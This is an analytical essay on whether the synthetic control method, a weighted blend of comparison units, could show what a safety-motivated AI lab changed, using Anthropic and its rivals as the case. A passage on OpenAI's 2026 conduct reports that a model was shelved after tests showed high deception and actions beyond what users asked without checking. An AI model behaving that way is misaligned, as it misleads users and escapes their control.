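# Can a weighted blend of rival AI developers show what a safety-motivated lab changed?

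## How a synthetic control works, and why one might be wanted for an AI lab

The synthetic control method estimates what would have happened to a country, region or organisation if some event had not affected it. Researchers take several similar units that the event did not affect, find a weighted average of them that resembled the affected unit before the event, and then measure how the two differ afterwards. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the economy of the Basque Country in northern Spain. Economists have since applied it to tobacco control, immigration, minimum wages and Britain's vote to leave the European Union. Nobody appears to have published a synthetic control study of an AI developer, but people who argue over whether one such company has done good or harm already make a rough version of the comparison in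 their heads.

Anthropic's critics say that it sped up AI progress and so brought the dangers of powerful AI nearer. A common reply on online forums about AI risk is that this doesn't show net harm even if it is true, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have led the frontier without Anthropic. People who reply this way therefore compare Anthropic with OpenAI point by point. They ask whether a frontier developer would otherwise have worked as closely with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. They also ask whether one would have run anything like Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a model with strong hacking skills so that they could secure their software. Where OpenAI looks weaker, they credit Anthropic with the difference.

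This reply is a good objection to anyone who compares Anthropic with an imaginary world that has no AI race. But whoever makes it has to choose what would have happened without Anthropic, and other people on the same forums choose differently. Some think a race with one fewer company would have been easier to stop, and some think other newcomers would have arrived anyway. The reply also includes no check on whether OpenAI resembled Anthropic.

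Anthropic is the leading example of a safety-motivated lab, which here means a developer of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) whose stated reason for existing is to reduce AI risk, whatever its conduct. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, roughly fourteen of them followed Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, out of OpenAI. Amodei counts the company among "safety advocates". In a passage that an online commenter, kouteiheika, quoted in December 2025, Anthropic describes its strategy as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The bet is a claim about what rivals would do in Anthropic's absence. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names those rivals as OpenAI, Google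 and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI.

Economists faced the same problem of choosing a fair comparison long ago. When David Card studied how the arrival of about 125,000 Cubans in 1980 affected Miami's labour market, he compared Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa–St. Petersburg, and justified the choice in a footnote. *Synthetic Control*, a chapter of an online textbook on causal inference, calls the selection ad hoc in retrospect, since a different set of cities might have given a different answer. The synthetic control method instead uses a calculation to choose the comparison.

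### From a missing outcome to a weighted average

Suppose a researcher tracks an outcome every year for one unit affected by an event and several that are not. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, use terms borrowed from medicine, calling the affected unit the "treated unit" and the event the "treatment". For an AI lab, the outcome might be the share of its staff who work on safety. The treatment could be the lab's founding, its motive or a single decision, and the research question depends on which is chosen.

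After the treatment, the treated unit has two possible outcomes at every date. Call the one that occurs Y1(treated). Call the one that would have occurred without the treatment Y1(untreated). This second outcome is the counterfactual, and nobody ever observes it. The effect of the treatment at that date is the difference:

effect = Y1(treated) − Y1(untreated)

The first term is on record, so estimating the effect only requires estimating the second, the counterfactual, as Abadie explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021). The formula applies separately at each date, so the effect can build up slowly or fade.

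One could estimate the missing term by extending the unit's old trend or by averaging a group of similar units. A 2018 Wall Street Journal article, reproduced in Abadie's lecture slides *Synthetic Controls* (2021), explains the problem with each method for Brexit. The old trend misses later changes in the world economy, and the average advanced economy isn't much like Britain's. Several groups of economists instead built a "doppelganger" Britain out of countries such as the United States, Canada, France and the Netherlands. They concluded that by early 2018 the vote to leave had already cost Britain about 2% of its GDP. Extending the old trend would work even less well for an AI lab, because its whole industry changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

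The doppelganger is a weighted average. The untreated units that may enter it form the donor pool. If there are J donors, numbered from 2 upwards because the treated unit is number 1, each gets a weight w, and the estimate of the missing outcome at any date is

estimated Y1(untreated) = w2·Y2 + w3·Y3 + …, with one term for each donor.

No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to 1. A simple average gives each of the J donors a weight of 1/J. A comparison with a single rival, such as the forum argument's comparison with OpenAI, gives that rival a weight of 1 and the others 0.

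These two restrictions keep the estimate within the range of real cases. If one donor scores 20 on some measure and another scores 40, a weighted average of the two must fall from 20 to 40. With many measures, the combinations that weighted averages can reach form the convex hull of the donors. A treated unit far outside the hull has no good synthetic control, and Abadie advises against using the standard method for it. Because the weights sum to one, no average of small labs can match the headcount of a big one, so the researcher must also correct for size. Economists do this by using income per head, and a study of AI labs would need something like the share of staff on safety work.

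What remains is to find the weights. The researcher chooses k characteristics that predict the outcome, often including earlier values of the outcome itself, and records them for every unit over the pre-treatment period, the T0 dates before the treatment. Any set of weights leaves a gap on each characteristic between the treated unit's value and the weighted average of the donors' values. The synthetic control is the set of weights that makes the following total as small as possible:

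v1·(gap in characteristic 1)² + v2·(gap in characteristic 2)² + … + vk·(gap in characteristic k)²

Squaring prevents a gap in one direction from cancelling a gap in the other. The constants v1 to vk determine how much each characteristic counts. A researcher can set them by judgement or by testing different values on pre-treatment data. To test them, the researcher splits the pre-treatment period in two, computes weights from the earlier part under various choices of v, and picks the choice that best predicts the treated unit's outcome in the later part. The researcher then uses those values of v to compute the final weights from the later part's data. The calculation uses no data from after the treatment.

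Abadie and colleagues give an intuition for why a blend that matches the treated unit well before the treatment should be a good counterfactual after it. Units that differ in some hidden but important respect will eventually diverge. If a blend has tracked the treated unit closely over many years, it probably resembles that unit in the hidden respects too, so a gap that opens after the treatment suggests that the treatment caused it. This argument depends heavily on having many years of close tracking before the treatment.

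### West Germany without reunification

The standard worked example is German reunification. West Germany merged with the much poorer East in 1990, and Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller studied how this affected West German income per head. They used data from 1960 to 2003 and a donor pool of 16 other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They matched on GDP per head and five other predictors of growth.

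The calculation gave Austria a weight of 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11 and the Netherlands 0.09. The other eleven countries, including France and the United Kingdom, got zero. To estimate what West German GDP per head would have been in, say, 1998 without reunification, one adds 42% of Austria's figure for that year, 22% of the American figure, and the corresponding shares for the other three countries. The table, from Abadie, shows how closely the blend matched West Germany before reunification. Most of the figures are averages over the 1980s.

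| | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Austria alone | Simple average of 16 donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head (dollars) | 15,808.9 | 15,802.2 | 14,817.0 | 13,669.4 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 59.8 |
| Inflation rate | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Industry share | 34.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.8 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Investment rate | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.9 |

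The synthetic version's GDP per head differs from West Germany's by less than seven dollars. Austria, the single most similar country, differs by nearly a thousand, and the simple average by more than two thousand. The one visible mismatch is inflation, which was so low in West Germany that no blend could match it while also fitting the other characteristics. After 1990, the real West Germany's GDP per head falls below the synthetic version's, and this remains true when Abadie drops any one of the five contributing countries and recomputes the weights.

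Even this well-known example has drawn serious criticism. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method" by Abadie*, objected that the original team left countries that did badly in the 1990s out of the donor pool, which could exaggerate the harm from reunification. He also found that the team measured GDP in current dollars but reported it as inflation-adjusted. When he used adjusted figures and tried every year from 1960 to 2003 as the reference year for prices, only 8 of the 44 synthetic controls showed an effect that passed even a lenient test of statistical significance.

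Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Erratum*, accepted that they had mislabelled the units but maintained that the analysis stands. In the companion *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (2025), they adjusted all the series for inflation before fitting and got almost the same weights, with Japan at 0.15 instead of 0.16. This addresses the complaint about labelling better than the one about reference years, because they divided every country's figure by the same American price index. Doing so cannot change how the countries compare with one another in a given year, and those comparisons are what change in Francis's exercise. In their defence, they say they know of no harmonised real series that covers West Germany and all the donors.

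A separate re-analysis, *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, found that the main estimate was stable but several robustness checks were more ambiguous, because splitting the pre-treatment period does not always identify a single best set of v's.

The formula removes the footnote, but someone still has to decide which countries may be donors and how to measure the outcome. OECD statisticians had at least been collecting roughly the same figures from all these countries for decades, whereas no equivalent body collects such figures from AI developers.

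### What a blend adds to a single comparison

Austria and the United States show why mixing helps. In the 1980s Austria was somewhat poorer than West Germany and traded far more for its size, with an openness score of 74.6 against West Germany's 56.8. The United States was richer and much less dependent on trade. Abadie and colleagues report that the best blend of only two countries is 0.76 Austria and 0.24 United States, which averages 15,580.9 dollars per head and 61.5 for openness. Working back from those averages gives American values of about 18,000 dollars and about 20. Neither country is a good stand-in for West Germany, but the blend is closer on both measures than either country alone because their differences from West Germany partly cancel out.

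The same could hold for AI labs. If one rival resembled the safety-motivated lab in size and another resembled it in research, a mixture might match it more closely than the best single rival. This is the method's main attraction for anyone unhappy with the forum argument, which compares the lab with OpenAI. A synthetic control compares it with the mixture of developers that behaved most like it beforehand, and the pre-treatment fit shows whether any mixture matched it closely.

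But averaging very different units can mislead. A weighted average of 75 and 20 can be close to 57 even though neither number is, and if growth depends on openness nonlinearly, the average of two extreme countries will behave differently from a country in the middle. Abadie therefore recommends limiting the donor pool to units that each resemble the treated one, even though the calculation also works with dissimilar units.

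Published weights also let critics challenge specific comparisons. The textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* describes an imagined seminar on a California policy in which Idaho has a weight of 0.3, and someone in the audience objects that Idaho is nothing like 30% of California. The objection is fair, but an ordinary regression, the more common tool, also amounts to a weighted average of the comparison units. Hardly anyone calculates those weights, so questionable ones can go unnoticed. When Abadie and his co-authors calculated them for Germany, they found that the regression had given negative weights to Greece (−0.09), Portugal (−0.08), Italy (−0.05) and Spain (−0.01). In effect, it estimated Germany's outcome partly by subtracting the outcomes of those four countries.

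Because the weights are visible, people who know the cases can help judge the comparison. Austria makes up 42% of it, so a specialist on the country can ask whether reunification drew trade and investment away from Austria. If a synthetic Anthropic were 60% OpenAI, anyone who had followed OpenAI closely could ask similar questions about it. Researchers can also publish the weights before the later outcomes are known, which stops them from trying different donors until they get a result they like.

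The method still leaves the researcher with only one treated case. *Springboards to overconfidence* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, criticises a synthetic control study of Philadelphia on this ground. The method was never meant to solve that problem, but using it seems to have led the researchers to make stronger claims than they could support. Something else particular to Philadelphia might have produced the gap between the city and its synthetic control. Anthropic is unusual in many ways besides its stated concern for safety, and any of them could produce a gap between it and a blend of its rivals.

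### What has to be true

The no-interference assumption, which matters especially for companies that compete, is that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. This means the donors went on exactly as they would have without the event. Statisticians include this assumption in the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) and call a breach of it a spillover. The forum argument also depends on it, because OpenAI's record shows what a frontier without Anthropic would have looked like only if OpenAI would have behaved the same way with no Anthropic to compete with, hire from or imitate.

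Abadie sets out several conditions of this kind, and he notes that most of them apply to any comparison of a few cases, whether or not the researcher computes weights. They therefore bind the person who compares Anthropic with OpenAI in a forum post as much as the economist with a spreadsheet:

- The effect must be large enough to stand out from the ordinary ups and downs of the outcome.
- Similar units must exist that neither adopted a similar treatment nor suffered large shocks of their own.
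- Nobody may have reacted to the treatment before its recorded start; if somebody did, the researcher should move the start date back.
- The treatment must leave the donors' outcomes unchanged.
- The treated unit must lie inside or close to the convex hull of the donors.
- The data must cover many dates before the treatment, and enough dates after it for the effect to appear.

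## What counts as the treatment: a founding, a motive or a decision

All these conditions refer to "the treatment", but people who ask what would have happened without Anthropic may mean different treatments. Some want to know how an ordinary company in Anthropic's place would have behaved (the replacement question). Others want to know how the industry would have developed if nobody had founded Anthropic (the absence question). Still others want to know how Anthropic's own conduct would have differed if it had made a particular decision differently. The table shows what a researcher would have to specify in each case.

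| Question | Unit | Treatment | Date | Untreated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Anthropic | Having the reduction of AI risk as its purpose | 2021, at its founding | The conduct of an ordinary company in the same position |
| Absence | The frontier AI industry | Anthropic's founding | 2021 | The industry's record with no Anthropic in it |
| Decision | Anthropic | Adopting its first Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Anthropic's conduct with no such policy |
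| Decision | Anthropic | Limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | April 2026 | Anthropic's conduct after some other choice about the model |

People who make the forum argument tend to switch from absence to replacement. They imagine the industry without Anthropic when they discuss who would otherwise have led the frontier, but imagine an ordinary company in its place when they compare its conduct with OpenAI's. The two comparisons can give opposite answers, because a company could behave much better than an ordinary one would have in its place and still make the industry more dangerous, for instance by making its rivals hurry.

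### One decision on one date

Of the three, the decision question suits the method best. Anthropic was less than three years old when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The company existed before and after the policy, the date is public, and the untreated outcome is the one the same company would have had without the policy.

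Decisions are also fairly easy to imagine away, for reasons VanderWeele (2018) discusses in *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"*. VanderWeele calls a hypothetical change well defined if stating it fixes a single outcome, or a single probability distribution over outcomes, for every unit, given the rest of the world and the laws of nature. It's easy to picture a patient taking pill B instead of pill A with everything else unchanged. It's much harder to picture a town at 30 degrees instead of 40, because the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns would have to change too, and they could change in many ways.

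Even the patient's choice is ambiguous if it matters whether the pill is taken in the morning or the evening. The Mythos decision is more ambiguous because Anthropic had several alternatives to giving the model to selected organisations. It could have released the model to everyone, with or without added safeguards, or kept it to itself. The restriction kept a strong hacking tool from attackers compared with a general release, but it put the tool in more hands than no release would have. A researcher who reports "the effect of the restriction" therefore needs to name the alternative for the claim to be definite. For the scaling policy, the alternatives include no policy, a vaguer one, and the same policy adopted a year later. Abadie mentions in a footnote that the outcome under treatment generally depends on when the treatment starts and on other features that his notation leaves out because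 they are fixed.

The outcome also has to be something other than the decision itself, because it would be circular to credit the scaling policy with giving Anthropic a scaling policy. A researcher could instead ask whether the policy changed the share of staff working on safety, or the time between finishing a model and releasing it. But even knowing the effects of ten such decisions wouldn't tell the researcher what the company's existence had changed, since without the company nobody would have faced those decisions in the same form.

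### A motive as a treatment

The replacement question makes Anthropic's motive the treatment. Epidemiologists have long argued over whether something like a motive can be a treatment, usually using body weight as their example.

In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins imagine two ways of making a man called Zeus gain 20 kilograms between his 35th birthday and the age of 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but has no fatal heart attack before 50 if he gains it by eating more. The effect of "a weight gain of 20 kilograms" therefore depends on how he gains it. A weight-loss pill doesn't raise this problem, because "taking the pill" already describes what somebody does.

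There are several ways to imagine Anthropic without its concern for AI risk. The same founders could have had no such worry, but then they might never have left OpenAI. Different founders could have had the same money, but they might have been worse at research or better at sales. Or the same founders could have had the same worries but investors who wouldn't tolerate those worries. Each change produces a different company with a different record, so "Anthropic without its motive" is as vague as Zeus's weight gain. It also resembles VanderWeele's town, since nobody can change the motive and leave everything else alone.

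The obvious remedy is to specify the change. A researcher might ask how the same people with the same funding would have behaved under an ordinary corporate charter and with no public commitment to safety. That question is much clearer, but it changes what is being studied. Hernán and Robins say of obesity that once we specify every detail of how somebody's weight changes, we are describing the effect of those interventions and no longer the effect of obesity. Similarly, the clearer question about Anthropic is mostly about charters and public commitments.

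Some epidemiologists and philosophers think this standard rules out too much. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016), Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce object that it would stop researchers from treating obesity, high blood pressure or high cholesterol as causes, though epidemiologists have long studied such states successfully. The computer scientist Judea Pearl goes further in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, where he argues that one thing can cause another whether or not anyone could intervene on it, and that interventions are just a convenient way to investigate causes. In *Authors' Reply to* (2016), Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce also complain that their opponents have never explained what makes an intervention well defined.

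Hernán and Robins more or less concede this last point. They say nobody needs to specify whether a jogger runs clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because scientists agree that the direction makes no difference. But later research could prove those scientists wrong. I find it hard to see what the equivalent agreement would be for AI companies.

A more practical reply accepts that vague causes come in versions and studies their effects. Besides no interference, SUTVA assumes that a treatment doesn't come in several versions that would lead to different outcomes, as VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) explain in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. Surgery breaks this assumption when some surgeons are better than others. A researcher can then study each surgeon separately, or estimate the average effect over all the surgeons a patient might get. A patient who can't choose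 the surgeon needs the average. Similarly, a philanthropist deciding whether to fund safety-minded founders in general might want the average effect over the kinds of company such founders create. But estimating that average takes records from many such companies, and Anthropic is only one version.

VanderWeele and Hernán also prove a result that helps with a single company. If a researcher only wants the effect on those who received the treatment, the version they received is already on record. The researcher then needs only a single version of the untreated state, provided the comparison group is otherwise comparable. For Anthropic, the difficulty is defining that untreated state, an "ordinary company". A synthetic control defines it through its weights. If the blend is 60% OpenAI, then "ordinary" means 60% OpenAI, including whatever motives OpenAI has. The result would estimate the effect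 of Anthropic's motive compared with that mixture of motives, and only if the companies were alike in every other respect that matters. Because Anthropic has had its motive since its first day, it has no earlier record on which to check the likeness.

Some questions about motive are easier because the vagueness doesn't affect the outcome. In an example from Hernán and Robins, employers see photographs of job applicants. If the outcome is who gets an interview, it doesn't matter how an applicant became obese, only that the employer sees them as obese. Likewise, if the outcome is how many researchers apply to Anthropic, the relevant motive is the one applicants believe it has. Whether its leaders are sincere matters more for what they do when safety and revenue conflict.

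### The missing outcome of an absent company

The absence question has a different problem. If nobody had founded Anthropic, it would have no staff, and the share of its staff working on safety would be zero divided by zero. The untreated outcome, Y1(untreated), is therefore undefined, not just unobserved. For a count, such as models released, researchers can record zero for the absent company, but then the "effect" is just the number of models Anthropic released, and there is nothing to estimate.

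People who ask the absence question want to know whether AI would be safer without Anthropic, not that number. The unit therefore has to be something that would exist with or without Anthropic, such as the whole frontier AI industry. The outcome might be the total number of people working on safety at all developers, or the date models reached some level of ability. This gives the untreated outcome a clear meaning, but the donor pool is empty because there is only one frontier AI industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can't serve as donors because they are now part of the treated unit.

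Economists who study what happens when a company enters a market avoid this problem by using places as units. For example, Wiltshire (2023), in *Walmart Supercenters and Monopsony Power*, studied US counties and took the opening of a county's first Supercenter, Walmart's largest type of store, as the treatment. A county has a level of employment whether or not it has a Walmart, so the untreated outcome makes sense.

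For donors, Wiltshire used 39 counties where local opponents had stopped Walmart from opening a first Supercenter. Bedford Township, Michigan, for instance, voted in 2003 against rezoning the land. Walmart chooses its locations, perhaps because it expects them to grow, so a county it never wanted could differ from those it chose in ways that no dataset records. Counties that it tried and failed to enter are more likely to share whatever attracted it. Wiltshire also dropped treated counties whose starting values lay outside the donors' range, leaving 505 to 578, depending on the outcome studied. He built a separate synthetic control for each one and averaged the gaps.

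Five years after a Supercenter opened, total employment in the county was 3.1% lower than its estimated level without the store. Without a correction for imperfect matching, the fall is 1.8%. Retail employment was about 1.9% higher, although that gain is statistically uncertain. The losses were among goods producers, where employment fell by 5.6%. Wiltshire attributes them to Walmart squeezing its suppliers and taking business from local shops, which had bought more from local manufacturers.

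These losses at other companies count as part of the effect because the county contains Walmart, its competitors and many of their suppliers. In a study with shops as units, the competing shops would have been contaminated donors. Effects could also spill over between counties, so Wiltshire excluded any donor in the same commuting zone as the treated county. If, as he argues, Walmart moved orders to large factories elsewhere, some of those factories could still have been in donor counties. But with hundreds of treated counties and most shopping done locally, this seems a much smaller problem than it would be for AI companies that sell to the same customers online.

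Researchers can also run out of untreated places to use as comparisons. Ride-hailing services such as Uber reached 46 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada within 22 months, according to *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024). By 2015, a researcher who wanted to compare New York or Los Angeles with cities that had no ride-hailing had to use places like Buffalo and Iowa City. Regulators in British Columbia kept these services out of Vancouver until January 2020, so *VancUber* instead built a synthetic Vancouver from cities that Uber or Lyft had entered in 2013, to estimate what would have happened if ride-hailing had come to Vancouver then. For public transport, San Diego got a weight of 0.43 and Oklahoma City 0.20. The estimated effect on ridership was small, with a confidence interval from −1.3% to 4.1%.

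One large unaffected city was enough to make that study possible. Answering the absence question the same way would require a second frontier AI industry that had developed without Anthropic.

### When the effect on rivals is the answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety-motivated lab has 300 safety researchers and its two rivals, which are about the same size, have 150 and 100. The industry total is 550. The lab has 175 more than an equal blend of its rivals, which averages 125.

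The effect of the lab's existence on the industry depends on how many safety researchers its rivals would have had without it. Perhaps the lab hired many researchers from the rivals, which would otherwise have had 330 and 270. The industry total would then have been 600, so the lab's existence reduced it by 50. Or perhaps the rivals expanded their teams to keep pace with the lab and would otherwise have had only 60 and 40, so its existence added 450. The lab's lead is 175 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

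Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, write down a model that makes room for this. Each unit's outcome may depend on which other units receive the treatment, so every unit has its own effect:

effect on unit i = Yi(when unit 1 is treated) − Yi(when no unit is treated)

This is the direct effect for unit 1 and a spillover for every other unit. A standard synthetic control estimates the direct effect under the no-interference assumption, which means that every spillover is zero. Researchers who doubt this assumption usually drop the donors they suspect are affected. Cao and Dowd instead estimate the spillovers along with the direct effect, and they note that the full set of effects can be of interest.

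One of their examples is California's cigarette tax. If Californians drive to Nevada to buy cheaper cigarettes, Nevada's sales no longer show what California's would have been without the tax. Someone estimating the tax's effect on California therefore has good reason to remove Nevada from the donor pool. But a health official who wants to know how the tax changed smoking across the region has to count Nevada's sales.

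Anyone asking the absence question about Anthropic is in the official's position. The effect on the industry is Anthropic's own contribution plus all the spillovers on its rivals, and the spillovers could easily be the larger part. But a synthetic control works only if the spillovers are zero or the researcher can remove them. If every rival copied every safety practice Anthropic introduced, the gap between Anthropic and the blend would be zero, even though Anthropic had changed the whole industry.

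A researcher could imagine Anthropic replaced by an ordinary company of its size or absent altogether, and each comparison requires different records from the rivals. For replacement, the researcher needs to know how OpenAI would have behaved while competing with the ordinary company, and for absence, how it would have behaved without either competitor. OpenAI's actual record shows neither kind of behavior, unless Anthropic made no difference to how OpenAI behaved.

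Much of the critics' charge in the forum argument concerns Anthropic's effect on its rivals. Showing that Anthropic behaves better than OpenAI doesn't answer that charge, because if the critics are right, Anthropic changed how OpenAI behaves.

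## Which AI developers could serve as donors

Several of Anthropic's rivals would make poor donors even if Anthropic had never influenced any of them, and those defects are easier to check than influence is. The rules for building a donor pool that Abadie illustrates with states and countries become four questions about a company:

- Did it avoid the treatment? A company that adopted something similar can't show what happens without it.
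- Does it resemble the treated lab in size, business and surroundings?
- Did it escape large shocks of its own during the study?
- Did somebody record its conduct on the same measure, over the same dates?

Abadie would drop a donor that had a shock only if that shock would not have affected the treated unit even without the treatment. ChatGPT's success affected every developer and would have affected an ordinary company in Anthropic's place, so a donor that experienced it is more useful than one that didn't.

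The table gives the answers to the four questions for the replacement question, where the treatment is Anthropic's motive and the study starts in 2021. Each company's name is followed by the year it began.

| Candidate | Avoided the treatment? | Resembles Anthropic? | Free of large shocks of its own? | Same measure, same dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Doubtful; safety was among its founding aims | Yes; its main business is also frontier models | No; a security incident and a states' lawsuit in 2026 | Only in recent years |
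| Google DeepMind (2010) | Doubtful; its founders worried about AI risk | Partly; similar research, but inside Google | No; Google merged it with another lab in 2023 | Only in recent years |
| Meta (2004) | Yes | Partly; advertising pays for its models | No; it rebuilt its AI division in 2025 | Only in recent years |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (2023) | Yes | Partly; it now belongs to a rocket company | No; SpaceX took it over | No; too young |
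| Microsoft (1975) | Yes | Little; it mostly sells software and cloud computing | Doubtful; it is a large investor in OpenAI | No; the main scorecard omits it |
| Mistral (2023) | Yes | Partly; it sells models, but is smaller and French | No obvious shock | No; too young |
| DeepSeek (2023) | Yes | Little; it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund | No; US limits on chip exports | No; too young |
| Alibaba (1999) | Yes | Little; a Chinese shopping and cloud group | No; US limits on chip exports | Only in recent years |
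| Moonshot (2023) | Yes | Partly; it sells models, but under Chinese rules | No; US limits on chip exports | No; too young |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | No; safety is its whole stated purpose | Little; it set out to sell nothing before superintelligence | No; a co-founder left for Meta in 2025 | No; too young |

No candidate passes all four tests. Whether a developer passes sometimes depends on the outcome under study, especially on the test for shocks. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The lawsuit could easily change how OpenAI treats teenage users, which would make OpenAI unsuitable as a donor in a study of child safety. It probably matters much less for a study of how many researchers work on alignment.

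Other shocks are a reason to keep American donors, because they affect Anthropic and its American rivals alike. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request and launched the model publicly on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An American company with equally capable models but without Anthropic's safety motivation would presumably have received similar orders. A blend of Mistral and Alibaba would not reflect that pressure, so a researcher might attribute the effects of government orders to Anthropic's own caution.

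### Rivals with safety aims of their own

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. If having a safety purpose is the treatment, both companies received at least some of it before Anthropic existed.

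It isn't obvious how much concern for safety should disqualify these two companies as donors. Anthropic more or less gives reducing AI risk as its whole reason for existing, and neither of them does. When Abadie and his co-authors studied California's 1988 tobacco programme, they excluded several states that had adopted large programmes of their own or raised tobacco taxes substantially, which required a judgement about what counted as large. A researcher can at least look up the tax on a packet of cigarettes, but there is no comparable figure for how much a company cares about safety.

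Keeping a partly treated donor makes the effect look smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full safety motive raises the share of staff working on safety by 10 percentage points, and that OpenAI's weaker motive raises it by 5. If OpenAI makes up 60% of the blend and the other donors have no such motive, the blend's share is 3 points too high. The estimated effect is then 7 points instead of 10.

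OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how hard it is to classify the company. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal story summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

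OpenAI had already slowed its work on the Astra models that summer. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to tighten network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had publicly delayed a model because of cybersecurity in particular before.

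Suppose a researcher counts the models each developer has withheld on safety grounds. If OpenAI has a large weight, the synthetic Anthropic also withholds models, so Anthropic's motive seems to make little difference to the count. That conclusion would be right if any company would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a developer with no interest in AI risk might have done so, because an agent that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is a bad product.

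But perhaps OpenAI shelved the model because of the safety aims it has had since 2015. The researcher would then be comparing two treated labs, which would be expected to behave alike. Or perhaps the Hugging Face incident had made OpenAI more careful, in which case the decision resulted from a shock specific to OpenAI. Jain's reasons fit all of these explanations. To choose between them, the researcher would want to see what a developer without safety aims did when its tests turned up a similar model.

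Public statements don't separate the companies well either. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in September 2026 in calling for slower AI development. The Future of Life Institute had warned in July against relying on such statements. It found that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from how their companies did business and which laws they supported. That is a reason to study conduct, but a researcher who defines the treatment as a safety motive still has to judge the companies' motives.

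Safe Superintelligence belongs with Anthropic among the treated units. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it with two others in 2024, and its only stated goal is to build safe superintelligence.

If the treatment is a decision, the companies' founding aims matter less, but donors may soon make similar decisions. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, followed by Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta, Microsoft and xAI in early 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve companies with such a document. Meta and Microsoft had promised theirs at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, so they may have changed their conduct before publishing anything. That leaves about eight months after Anthropic's policy in which Meta and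 Microsoft had neither adopted nor promised one.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has a similar problem, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview within three months. Developers with weaker models kept releasing them normally, but those releases don't show what Anthropic would otherwise have done with Mythos, because a developer whose model can't break into software doesn't have to decide whether to restrict one that can.

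### Donors younger than Anthropic

Five of the ten candidates were founded after Anthropic: xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023, and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. They therefore have no record from before 2021. This matters less for later treatments, because by April 2026 the four companies founded in 2023 had each been operating for about three years. That is short for a synthetic control, but better than having no earlier record.

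It's also possible that some of these companies exist only because Anthropic does. One commenter on an online forum said the start-ups xAI and Inflection arguably started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had pushed the race "to fever pitch". Another thought they would more likely have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The first replied that, without the split, they might not have grown so quickly or attracted such large investments.

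This disagreement was partly about which treatment they had in mind. The person who thought the start-ups would have appeared anyway was imagining a world in which Anthropic existed but declined to partner with Amazon, while the other was imagining a world without Anthropic.

The founding dates help a little in judging whether Anthropic influenced these companies. Inflection began in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, so ChatGPT can't explain its founding, though it may well explain its 2023 funding. xAI began after ChatGPT, when an entrepreneur had plenty of reasons to start an AI company whether or not Anthropic existed. But neither date rules out Anthropic's influence, since people can start a company for several reasons.

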